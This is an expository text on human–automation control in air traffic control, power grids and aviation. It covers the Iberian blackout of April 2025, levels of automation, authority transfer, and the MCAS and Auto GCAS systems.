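The researchers designed a digital assistant to handle a simple landing at the quieter airport. The controller approves a route beforehand, with an inner and an outer margin. The assistant gives the pilot the expected clearances at the right moments. If the aircraft drifts outside the inner margin, the assistant asks the pilot to return to the route. If the aircraft also leaves the outer margin, the assistant sends it into a holding pattern and notifies the controller. Holding loosens the coupling between the airports because the controller can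 finish the work at one before attending to the other.

Five experienced Swedish controllers each tried the assistant in two simulated scenarios, with a researcher playing its part behind the scenes. In one, a flight approached the quiet airport about nine minutes in, while traffic built up at the other. All five activated the assistant, but some needed several reminders. In the other scenario, the assistant reported something on the runway and put the aircraft into a hold. All five let it handle the approach up to the final landing clearance. The assistant had taken over some of the talking but still relied on sound to get the controller's attention, and some controllers said its alert was hard to hear while they were talking to pilots at the other airport.

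The controllers wanted the assistant to follow a known procedure and report its progress, not to be creative. Lundin Palmerius and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed program of steps over an assistant that works out its own solutions. Their trial covered one aircraft at an otherwise empty airport, and they leave open how much work it takes to monitor the assistant.

### Automation as another process to monitor

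Monitoring the assistant takes work because automation is itself a process that changes over time. In their paper on the en-route assistant, Lundberg and colleagues treat automation as a third type of process, alongside the traffic and the controller's own work, and say it can become a benefit or a hazard. The controller has to track what the assistant is doing and anticipate how it will respond if the traffic changes.

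Checking on an assistant can use up most of the time saved by delegating to it, as the flight from Norway to Poland shows. Suppose a controller spends 6 seconds every 3 minutes checking whether the direct route is clear of the restricted area. Over half an hour, that takes 60 seconds. Telling the assistant to do it takes 5 seconds, which saves 55. But if the controller doesn't quite trust the assistant and looks at it for 8 seconds every 5 minutes, those six looks take 48 seconds, and the saving falls to 7. These times are invented, but designers can make the same comparison with real ones. The comparison leaves out the disruption to other work, which depends more on the number of looks than on their length.

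### What en-route controllers would delegate

Lundberg and colleagues tested their assistant in a one-day workshop. Two controllers tried two prepared concepts in a simulator while the other participants watched and commented, and the group then designed a new concept together. The three experts on site were a controller with 25 years of experience, another with 35, and someone who had trained as a controller but never worked as one. A fourth person had limited participation online, and a fifth joined for the design session.

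In the first concept, the assistant made contact from a neighbouring sector to coordinate a route close to the border. The controllers considered this workable but complained that it showed them too much about traffic in a sector that wasn't theirs.

In the second concept, the assistant offered to take over one aircraft and solve its conflicts with three others. The controllers doubted this would work because any of the pilots might ask for a new route. They regarded the whole traffic situation as "dynamically coupled and uncertain". They didn't know how the assistant would react to a route change, and wanted to know what it would take into account before they handed anything over. They also worried about losing their skills if it handled most conflicts and returned only the difficult ones.

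The more aircraft a solution depends on, the more likely it is that at least one will change its route. If each of the three other aircraft has a 10 per cent chance of doing so before the conflicts are over, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will. If the solution also depends on seven more aircraft nearby, the chance is 65 per cent. The controller would have to keep following the conflicts to notice when the assistant's solution stopped working, so delegating them would save little effort.

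The group designed the third concept, the watch for a direct route past a restricted area, and the researchers built a working version the same day. The restricted area does not move, so whether an aircraft can fly directly past it depends only on that aircraft's position. The controllers kept the task of checking for conflicts, which other pilots can affect.

A task is therefore easier to delegate when its process is nearly independent of the others. The simple landing at an empty airport is an example. Lundberg and colleagues similarly conclude that designers need to consider what counts as an independent process in focus.

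The evidence is suggestive at best. The group was very small, and people tend to like a concept they have just designed. The concepts also differed in ways other than coupling. A wrongly solved conflict is dangerous, while a missed direct route wastes fuel, and the third concept left the final decision with the controller. A better test would offer controllers an assistant that solves conflicts between two aircraft with no other traffic nearby. If they still refused it, coupling would not be their main objection.

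### How many machines one person can supervise

An operator who supervises several independent machines couples them through attention in the same way as the tower controller. The number that one person can handle is called the *fan-out*. A common estimate uses a machine's *neglect time* $t_n$, which is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its *interaction time* $t_i$, which is how long the operator needs to set it going again:

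$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{t_n}{t_i} + 1.$$

With a neglect time of four minutes and an interaction time of one minute, the fan-out is five machines per operator. While one machine works alone, the operator can spend a minute on each of the other four and return just as the first needs attention.

This schedule has no slack, and it works only if the machines take turns. In practice, two may need attention at once, and one of them has to wait. The operator may also fail to notice that a machine has stopped, or need time to recall what it was doing. Mary Cummings and colleagues, who study the control of several unmanned aircraft by one person, therefore add waiting time $t_w$ to the estimate:

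$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{t_n}{t_i + t_w} + 1.$$

Waiting time depends on the number of machines, so finding the operator's limit requires trying different numbers. Under the table's assumptions, neglect and interaction times are exponentially distributed with means of 4 minutes and 1 minute, and the operator notices each request immediately and handles requests in order.

| Machines | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
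|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 28 seconds | 3.7 |
| 4 | 69% | 48 seconds | 3.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 75 seconds | 2.8 |

Once the waiting time for each number of machines is counted, an operator can handle three machines but not four. Queues alone cut the estimate from five to three, even though an operator with three machines is idle almost half the time. That idle time keeps the waits short, though an employer may see it as waste.

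Whether five machines are too many depends on what happens to a machine while it waits. Warehouse robots can stop safely, and going from three to five raises the average number working at any moment from 2.2 to 3.2, so the extra robots are still worth having. An aircraft on approach can't stop, and it needs its clearances at particular moments. The holding pattern in the remote tower study helps because it turns a request with a deadline into one that can wait.

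These averages also assume that the machines run into trouble independently. If a storm reaches five drones together, all five may need attention at once, and the last will wait four minutes. If each needs help within two and a half minutes, the operator will reach two of them too late. Fan-out measured on calm days is therefore a poor guide to fan-out in a storm. The same caution applies to a person supervising several AI agents that depend on one another's work.

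### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost their electricity supply at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, which describes the blackout as the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years and the first to involve excessive voltage. The expert panel found no single cause.

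Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Grid operators can connect large coils called *shunt reactors* to absorb the excess.

The table lists the main ways equipment and operators affected voltage in Spain. It draws on ENTSO-E and on *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by EPRI, an American research institute.

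| Equipment | Control in Spain at the time |
|---|---|
| Shunt reactors and capacitors | Mostly manual |
| Transmission lines switched in or out to adjust voltage | Manual |
| Transformers with adjustable voltage ratios | Some manual, some automatic |
| Nuclear, coal, gas and hydroelectric generators | Automatic, towards a voltage target set by the grid operator |
| Wind and solar plants | No response to voltage; reactive power in a fixed ratio to output |
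| Overvoltage protection | Automatic; disconnects equipment when the voltage is too high |
| Emergency load shedding | Automatic; disconnects customers when the frequency is too low |

The trouble began with a different process: the grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the blackout, from 12:03 to 12:08 and from 12:19 to 12:22. *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report, describes how Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which also raised the voltage. The operators had disconnected some reactors too, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. They began to reconnect reactors, and by 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was in use.

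From 12:32:00 the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts, and because they kept a fixed ratio of reactive power to output, they also absorbed less reactive power. EPRI notes that such plants had been responding to market prices that morning, cutting output when the price fell below zero. One loop was setting the goals of another, since the market influenced how much the plants produced, and their output affected a voltage that the market price didn't reflect.

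At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected because of overvoltage, and the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and another 928 megawatts across several provinces within the next two seconds. At 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected at 12:33:21.

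Each time generation was lost, less reactive power was absorbed, so the voltage rose and more plants disconnected. Whether such a cascade stops depends on the strength of the coupling. If every 100 megawatts lost caused another 50 to disconnect, and those another 25, and so on, the total would level off at 200 megawatts. If every 100 caused 100 or more, the cascade would continue until nothing was left to disconnect. Each of the three recorded losses was larger than the one before, although other changes on the grid also contributed to them.

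The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the rapid rise and the first of these disconnections, and another 22 before Spain and Portugal lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid. They had the equipment and the authority to use it, but their time margin was negative. According to ENTSO-E, they couldn't connect the remaining reactors in time because manual switching takes too long.

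EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, the operators disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of a direct-current link. Control-room analysis tools typically recalculate risks every 5 to 15 minutes, so several quick actions can leave operators relying on outdated results. EPRI doesn't know which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed. Its criticism of the grid operator calls for some caution, because two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review and it relies on the panel's earlier factual report.

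The companies and the grid operator have reason to disagree about the generators that were supposed to control voltage automatically. EPRI says that unusually few were running. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that it had scheduled enough, including for dynamic voltage control. The panel found that some generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, and that the rules didn't specify how quickly generators had to respond. It did not assign liability, but it rejected the popular explanation that the grid lacked *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the grid synchronized.

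The panel recommends controlling shunt reactors automatically and having wind and solar plants respond to voltage wherever possible. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. There is a good case for automation because no operator could have worked through the problem in a minute.

But some of the grid's fast automation didn't help. Load shedding worked as designed, disconnecting customers to correct a shortage of generation. That doesn't lower excessive voltage, and EPRI thinks the disconnections may have raised it further, because lines with less load produce more reactive power. The overvoltage protection also acted within moments to protect individual plants, which endangered the rest. Many of its settings didn't meet the requirements or suit the needs of the grid.

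The human operators probably had their best opportunity in the ten minutes after the second oscillation, when they could have connected more reactors by hand. By 12:32, however, the oscillations had died down and the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, within its normal range. To act in that period, the operators would have had to recognize that the grid was fragile even though its main measurements looked acceptable.

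## Who decides, and how authority changes hands

The panel that investigated the Iberian blackout wants shunt reactors to switch automatically because people are too slow. That would transfer authority from the operators to a machine. Designers can grant a machine several degrees of such authority, and can let it pass back and forth between operators and machine while the process runs.

### Suggest, ask, wait or act

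A tool can have different degrees of authority to act on the same calculation. For example, a conflict tool might calculate that turning aircraft B ten degrees right will keep it clear of aircraft A. It could display this turn as a suggestion. It could prepare the instruction and transmit it when the controller presses a button. It could announce that it will transmit in 20 seconds unless the controller stops it. Or it could transmit at once and report afterwards.

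Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, arranged such options on a scale of ten levels of automation. They were studying remotely operated underwater robots and thought full autonomy was beyond the technology of the time. The table follows the shorter version in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), and its last column applies the scale to aircraft B.

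| Level of automation | The computer's part | If the controller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | B flies on |
| 2 | Lists all the options | B flies on |
| 3 | Lists a few options | B flies on |
| 4 | Suggests one option | B flies on |
| 5 | Acts if the controller approves | B flies on |
| 6 | Acts unless the controller vetoes in time | B turns |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | B turns |
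| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | B turns |
| 9 | Acts, and decides for itself whether to report | B turns |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the controller | B turns |

A system can automate different parts of its work to different levels, so Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An ordinary conflict-detection tool ranks high on the first two because it collects radar data and projects flight paths without help. It ranks at level 1 on the other two because the controller chooses the turn and radios it to the pilot. A cockpit collision-avoidance system also chooses the manoeuvre, but usually leaves the flying to the pilot.

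### Approval at six levels of cognitive control

Sheridan and Verplank's scale measures how the human and the machine divide a decision, but not how much depends on that decision. Every row of the next table describes automation at level 5, which asks for approval and acts only if the human gives it.

| Level of cognitive control | What the controller approves |
|---|---|
| 6 Frames | Treating a silent aircraft as an emergency |
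| 5 Goals | Getting a delayed flight to its connection on time, as well as keeping it separated |
| 4 Values | Letting two aircraft pass 6 miles apart instead of 8, to save fuel |
| 3 Generic plans | Turning one aircraft behind the other |
| 2 Implementation | Turning aircraft B ten degrees right |
| 1 Physical | Transmitting this message |

A controller who approves the message at level 1 can stop it, but by then the automation has already classified the situation and chosen a response. Approving the frame at level 6 lets the controller influence every later step, although the automation works out the details. Similarly, a machine that repeats one fixed plan has much less autonomy than one that weighs goals and devises its own plans, even if both need approval to act.

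### The dispute over levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that a single scale of autonomy confuses two senses of the word. *Self-sufficiency* is the ability to do a task without help, and *self-directedness* is freedom from outside control. A machine that could do a whole job alone, but starts each step only when a person requests it, is fully self-sufficient and not at all self-directed, so calling it "semi-autonomous" would be wrong in both senses.

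They also doubt that the levels form an order. Suppose a tool finds twelve ways to solve a conflict and shows the controller three. On the scale, this counts as low automation because the controller makes the choice. But if the controller has no other way to learn about the remaining nine, the tool has made most of the decision.

Sheridan and Verplank's original scale was a table covering a single elementary decision. It showed what the human and the computer each did, with arrows marking the order, but later researchers applied a condensed list to whole systems. Johnson and colleagues point out that any machine is fully autonomous if its task is small enough. For example, a self-driving car that can finish a race course alone can't necessarily run an errand such as fetching groceries.

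In one proposed method, *interdependence analysis*, the designer lists what the human and the computer each do at every step and what each needs from the other. To approve a turn the tool suggests, for instance, a controller needs to know what the turn is, the reasoning behind it and the tool's confidence level. The tool needs the approval and any limits on how it may act. Approval is a hard constraint, because the tool can't act without it. Other needs are soft, such as a progress report that the task doesn't strictly require.

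Suppose a designer lets the tool go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for the controller to ask. This change moves the tool up the scale. The analysis shows that the controller can no longer see the options or steer the selection. That information is more useful to a designer than a number, but Johnson and colleagues demonstrate the analysis on one constructed example and don't test whether designers who use it build better systems.

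Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* challenges the scale's predictive record. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments had found that higher automation improves routine performance but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure. Only four of those experiments used participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four and added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator.

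Of the 15 correlations listed between automation and human performance, workload or awareness, 12 are zero, meaning that the experiment found no statistically significant difference. Small experiments often find none even when a difference exists. Two of the other three correlations contradict the expected pattern. Routine performance got worse with more automation in one experiment, and nuclear operators' awareness improved in another. Nobody has therefore established the pattern among professionals, though it may still exist.

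Jamieson and Skraaning also report that some practitioners have given up on levels of automation. A US aviation working group found in 2013 that several airlines had begun with rigid levels for cockpit automation and then dropped them. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which don't form a ranked order. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

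Jamieson and Skraaning were responding to David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation in the same journal issue. Kaber agrees that the evidence is inconsistent and wants more detailed levels that describe how people actually respond. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) explains that such descriptions would support more detailed design frameworks, and he has tried this with the levels for automated cars. In response to earlier critics, including Bradshaw, he has argued that they confuse automation with autonomy and that engineers must eventually specify who does what in each situation. He also considers levels handy and is reluctant to discard them without a replacement. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a model that predicts badly isn't handy, and that critics don't need an alternative before they reject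 it.

Sheridan has never made strong claims for the scale. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the 1978 work wasn't meant to guide design. In a comment on Kaber's article, quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he says that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

Kaber is right that somebody has to write down what the machine may do, and the scale does this concisely for a single decision. For example, it distinguishes a tool that waits for approval from one that acts unless someone vetoes it. The scale is also used to predict how well professionals will work with the resulting system, but it has not been shown to do this reliably.

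Regulators still use levels. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2024), in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, sorts AI systems into six classes and states how much authority the user keeps in each.

| EASA class | What the AI system does | The user's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user acquire or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full |
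| 2A | Carries out actions under the user's direction | Full |
| 2B | Decides and acts under the user's supervision | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the user when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

A tool that proposed a turn for aircraft B would be in class 1B, and one that transmitted the turn unless the controller objected would probably be in 2B. The term "partial" authority doesn't specify how long the controller has to object, and a few seconds can determine whether the controller is able to use the veto.

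### When nobody answers

Approval and veto give different results only when the human does not answer in time. Suppose a tool proposes 100 turns, 90 good and 10 bad, and the controller's answers are always correct. If the controller answers 60 per cent of each kind in time, a tool that needs approval carries out 54 good turns and no bad ones, while a tool that acts unless vetoed carries out all 90 good turns and 4 bad ones. On a busy day, when the controller answers only 20 per cent in time, the first tool carries out 18 good turns and no bad ones, while the second carries out 90 good turns and 8 bad ones.

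The second tool has conditional authority from the start because its designers let it act if nobody objects before the timer runs out. It decides more turns alone as the controller gets busier.

In Sheridan and Verplank's original wording for level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed version of this level gives the human a "restricted time" to veto. The original wording makes the designer responsible for leaving enough time. Johnson and colleagues also note that the original diagram for this level includes no function for stopping the computer, although the description depends on one.

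Silence is also ambiguous, because the controller may agree with the proposal, may not have seen it, or may be talking to another pilot. Under a timer, all three count as consent. Designers could start the timer only after the controller acknowledges the proposal, and could choose a more cautious action in case no acknowledgement comes.

Requiring approval can be risky because the process keeps changing while the tool waits. If aircraft A and B are converging and nobody approves the turn, they lose separation. A good default has acceptable consequences when nobody is paying attention. For example, the en-route assistant with timed questions could safely let a question about a shorter route lapse, because the aircraft would stay on its current, longer one.

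### Starting, accepting and completing a transfer

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, distinguish *human-initiated* transfers of authority, in which the person stays in command, from *machine-initiated* transfers, in which the machine determines when to take or return authority. Machine-initiated transfers conflict with a common principle in aviation that the human must always have final authority.

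The receiving party should normally have to accept control before it changes hands. When one pilot hands the aircraft to another, the second says "I have control" and the first confirms it. When an aircraft approaches a sector border, the next sector's controller accepts it before the current controller hands it over. If the next controller doesn't accept, the current one remains responsible for the aircraft and must turn it or put it in a holding pattern.

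Some car automation switches off without confirming that the driver has taken over. In the basic model of conditional automation in SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, the system determines when to issue a takeover request, then switches off after an appropriate time. Takeover times vary so much that some drivers won't have responded by then.

Flemisch and colleagues distinguish trading authority from trading control. In a transfer between controllers, authority and control pass at almost the same time. If the automation switches off while the driver is still looking for the steering wheel, the driver has full authority, and probably the responsibility too, but nobody has control of the car. The automation should therefore keep steering until it detects that the driver is steering or the car has stopped.

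An emergency transfer of control can't always wait for acceptance. A pilot who has lost consciousness can't accept or decline, so a machine that may act only with consent couldn't help in that case.

The receiver also needs to know about the process and what the other party has been doing to it. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines high over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the control wheel further and further left. When the captain switched the autopilot off, its correction stopped, and the aircraft rolled to the right and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. In its 1986 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) criticised the captain for failing to monitor the instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. The instruments showed the developing roll, but the autopilot masked how much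 correction it was applying.

Control engineers handle a similar problem between two automatic controllers with *bumpless transfer*, in which the new controller starts from the old one's current output. When a person takes over, the automation can show in advance how much effort it is applying, for instance by indicating that the wheel is near its limit. It also has to pass on unfinished work. If a tool turns aircraft B ten degrees off its route and then fails, the air traffic controller needs to know that B still needs an instruction to return.

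### The Reduced Autonomy Workspace

The *Reduced Autonomy Workspace* is a four-phase design approach for bringing in a human before the automation has to stop. Its worked example is the imaginary system that consulted a controller about flight SAS123.

1. The automation identifies a need for help. In the example, its best turn for SAS123 would break the sector-border rule.
2. It evaluates whether to consult the controller, when, and in what form. To do so, it monitors the controller's attention and workload.
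3. The controller perceives the question and responds, if there is time. A positive answer means that the controller will ask the neighbouring sector for permission.
4. The automation carries out the best turn if the answer is yes, and its second choice if the answer is no or never comes.

In this example, only one decision passes to the controller. The automation handles the task before and after that decision, so the controller doesn't have to reconstruct the whole situation or learn how the automation had been managing it.

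Each part of the second phase prevents a particular problem. Automation that never considers whether to ask will interrupt the controller every time, like an alarm. If it considers whether to ask but not when, it will interrupt less often, but still like one. A question at the wrong level, such as "left or right?", takes an unpredictable time to answer, which makes it harder for the automation to time its next question.

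The designers therefore let the timing vary but fix the level of the question in advance, so the controller knows what kind of question to expect. They also suggest that a growing number of unanswered questions would be a sign that something in the system needs attention.

They argue that controllers who work this way don't need to monitor the automation, because it will signal when it needs help. That would remove one of the oldest problems with automation, but the prediction comes from a scripted scenario and no trial with controllers has yet supported it. The scenario also assumes that the automation represents the traffic correctly and can measure the controller's workload.

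The first assumption is the weaker one because automation can request help at its limits only if it detects them, and a faulty sensor may give no sign of a problem. The designers restrict the approach to situations where a missed answer would reduce efficiency but not safety. They keep alarms and backup systems for critical situations.

### The case for letting the machine take over

Inagaki and Sheridan consider situations in which a missed answer can be fatal. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver doesn't react. The computer can sound a warning, or it can brake. Let $d$ be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, $n$ the probability that it notices the driver isn't braking, and $r$ the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. If the computer's errors about the traffic and about the driver are independent, the probabilities of preventing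 the accident are

$$P_{\text{warning}} = d\,n\,r, \qquad P_{\text{braking}} = d\,n.$$

Because $r$ can't exceed 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many of these accidents as a warning does. With invented values of $d = 0.95$, $n = 0.99$ and $r = 0.8$, a warning prevents 75 per cent of them and automatic braking prevents 94 per cent.

The computer can also mistake a safe situation for a dangerous one. If it does so with probability $f$, it will brake or warn needlessly in a fraction $f\,n$ of the safe situations in which the driver isn't braking. The probability is the same for warnings and braking, but Inagaki and Sheridan note that a needless warning mainly reduces the driver's trust, while needless braking may cause the car behind to hit this one.

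The overall comparison therefore depends on how rare danger is. Suppose $f$ is one in a thousand, and there are 10,000 safe situations for every dangerous one that the driver misses. Over those situations, automatic braking prevents 0.19 more accidents than warnings do and brakes needlessly about ten times, or about 53 needless stops for each extra accident prevented. If more than one in 53 of those stops caused an equally bad collision, warnings would be the better choice, even though braking prevents more of the original accidents.

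The computer can reduce $f$ by waiting for more information, but waiting leaves the driver less time to respond to a warning, so $r$ falls. The delay reduces the benefit of automatic braking much less, because automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. A machine that acts by itself can therefore wait longer for stronger evidence before acting.

Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who is about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. To prevent the lane change, the machine could use *hard protection*, which ignores the driver's steering for a while, or *soft protection*, which stiffens the wheel, though the driver can still turn it with enough force. Soft protection leaves the driver the final say, which matters most when the computer has misjudged the other car.

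In an earlier paper, Inagaki applied probability to rejected take-offs. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot has to decide whether to stop or continue. Code7700's *Abort Authority* explains that the pilot must have decided by the time the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, because that is the highest speed at which the pilot can take the first action, such as braking, and still stop within the planned distance.

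Suppose V1 is 140 knots, and the aircraft gains 3 knots a second and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. If the pilot starts braking one second after V1, the aircraft needs about 110 metres more runway. On a runway with no spare length, it would reach the end at about 50 knots.

AIN (2015) reports figures from a US training aid covering about 430 million take-offs from 1958 to 2003. Pilots rejected 143,000 of them, or one in 3,000, and just 97 of those rejections ended in fatal accidents or serious damage. Only 21 per cent of the 97 involved engine failure, so a machine that decided whether to reject a take-off only when an engine failed could have helped in at most about 20 of them.

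Inagaki concludes that authority should depend on the situation rather than always rest with the pilot or the machine. An invented example shows why this could be true. Suppose a pilot makes the right choice in 98 per cent of cases and a computer in 95 per cent. With six seconds left before V1, the pilot should decide. With one second left, suppose 30 per cent of the pilot's choices take effect too late. The pilot's choice is then both right and in time in only 69 per cent of cases, so the computer should decide.

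If half of the cases are early and half late, always leaving the decision to the pilot succeeds in 83 per cent of cases, always leaving it to the computer in 95 per cent, and switching between them in 96.5 per cent. The 1.5-point gain from switching would disappear if the switch caused failures through confusion in three of every hundred late cases. A needless stop is most dangerous just before V1, where the computer's speed helps most, so the case for giving the computer authority depends heavily on how rarely it is wrong.

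### Ground-collision avoidance and MCAS

Two aircraft systems can take control without the pilot's approval. Both belong at level 7 or higher on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but one has saved pilots' lives and the other contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters in 2014. It protects pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated on a target for too long. The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If that path is about to touch the ground, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot.

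NASA, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Auto GCAS therefore waits until almost the last moment, when hardly any pilot would still be planning to pull up without help. As in Inagaki and Sheridan's analysis, a system that doesn't have to leave time for a human to react can use that time to reduce the uncertainty in its prediction.

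The *Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (MCAS) compensated for a change in how the Boeing 737 MAX handles when its nose is high relative to the airflow. The change comes from the aircraft's engines, which are larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It operated only in manual flight with the flaps up, and it activated based on the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the airflow. The aircraft has two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

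On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to hold it up, according to the final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019). The pilots could stop each push with the trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches, moving the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 degrees after each full push, three pushes would leave the stabiliser 3 degrees further nose-down, more than MCAS could command in a single push.

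Pilots also had a pair of switches that cut off electric power to the stabiliser. On the same aircraft's previous flight, the crew used them and landed safely with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit. Neither crew had read about MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of the flight manuals.

The NTSB (2019) found in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* that Boeing had expected crews to recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it quickly. Boeing's tests had not reproduced the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On the accident flights, these included airspeed and altitude alerts and a control column that vibrated to warn of a stall.

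In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same fault after Boeing had told airlines about it. They used the cut-out switches, which cut off the electric power as designed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they weren't strong enough to turn the stabiliser back with the hand wheel. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes |
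|---|---|---|
| Authority | One brief recovery when a crash is imminent | Repeated pushes for as long as the sensor showed a high angle |
| Information for the machine | Predicted flight path and terrain map, with checks on the data | One angle-of-attack sensor, with no comparison to the other |
| Information for the pilots | Pilots train with the system | The manuals didn't describe it |
| Override | Pilots can cancel the recovery from the control stick | Trim switches paused it; cut-out switches stopped it but left only the hand wheel |

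The comparison has limits. Fighter pilots wear equipment for manoeuvres that would injure airline passengers, and MCAS couldn't have activated only at the last moment because it was designed to make the controls feel right well before a stall. But a system that acts often can still check its data, limit its total effect and leave the pilots a usable way to stop it.

*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US Federal Aviation Administration, 2020) lists the changes made to MCAS after the crashes. The revised system compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome its effect by pulling back on the control column. Boeing also added MCAS to the manuals and to pilot training. MCAS still moves the stabiliser without the pilots' approval, so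 its level of automation is the same as before the crashes.

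## When the operator is in control and when embedded in a system

The crews of the two 737 MAX flights that crashed worked their controls almost to the end, and the aircraft responded to many of their inputs, but MCAS kept pushing the nose down. An operator is in control only if they can still change where the process goes, rather than just supply inputs to it.

An operator was *in control* if, had they wanted a different outcome within their authority, they could have noticed the need to act, decided and acted in time, and the process would then have produced that outcome. They were *embedded* if the system used their contribution but would have taken much the same course whatever they preferred.

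Suppose two controllers each reject a tool's proposal to turn aircraft B. The first then has three minutes to find another solution, while the second sees the tool turn aircraft A ten seconds later as part of the same plan. Both rejections changed what an aircraft did, but only the first controller could change the plan.

A person can also lose control without being embedded in a system. The Iberian grid operators couldn't stop the cascade of disconnections, but nobody else was directing it either.

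### Four tests of control

The earlier sections suggest four things to check. The first is which points in the control loop the person holds. To redirect a process, a person needs a perception point that reveals the problem, a decision point where they may choose differently, and an action point that affects the process. Someone who reads out instructions composed by a computer has many action points but no decision points.

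Whether an operator is in control also depends on the level of cognitive control at which they decide. Lundberg and colleagues argue in their drone-traffic study that a human who is free only at level 1, steering, is largely controlled by the automation, because they choose how to move but not where to go or why. However, an operator can be in control without deciding at every level. En-route controllers have never chosen the goals of their work, but they still control how they separate two aircraft.

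The time margin matters as much as either of these, because a decision that always comes too late has no effect. A busy day gives a better estimate of that margin than an average one.

The last check is whether the person can override the arrangement or leave it, and what happens to the process if they do. According to Lundberg and colleagues, a controller working manually can handle only about 7 to 15 aircraft in a sector. If automation allows the sector to hold 30, the controller may still have a switch that turns the automation off, but can't safely use it. An operator can therefore lose the ability to override because traffic has grown, even if no one has changed the rules.

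An operator who fails even one of the tests may not be in control, so the results can't be added up into a score. Whether an operator is in control also depends on the process and period being considered. An air traffic controller may be in control of one pair of aircraft but embedded with respect to the flow of traffic through the sector.

### One controller, three divisions of work

The same controller could work with three kinds of automation. The first warns of conflicts and leaves the rest to the controller. The second solves conflicts and refers exceptions to the controller, such as flying closer to a border than the rules allow. The third monitors the traffic and composes every instruction, which the controller checks and transmits. All the numbers are invented.

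| | Tool that warns | Automation that consults | Automation that composes instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in the sector | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Points the controller holds | All three kinds | Decisions about exceptions | Approval and transmission |
| Highest level of those decisions | 4, values | 5, goals | 1, physical |
| Time | Minutes for most conflicts | 20 seconds for each question | 40 seconds for each instruction |
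| Override | Ignore the tool | Take back some aircraft | Withhold an instruction |

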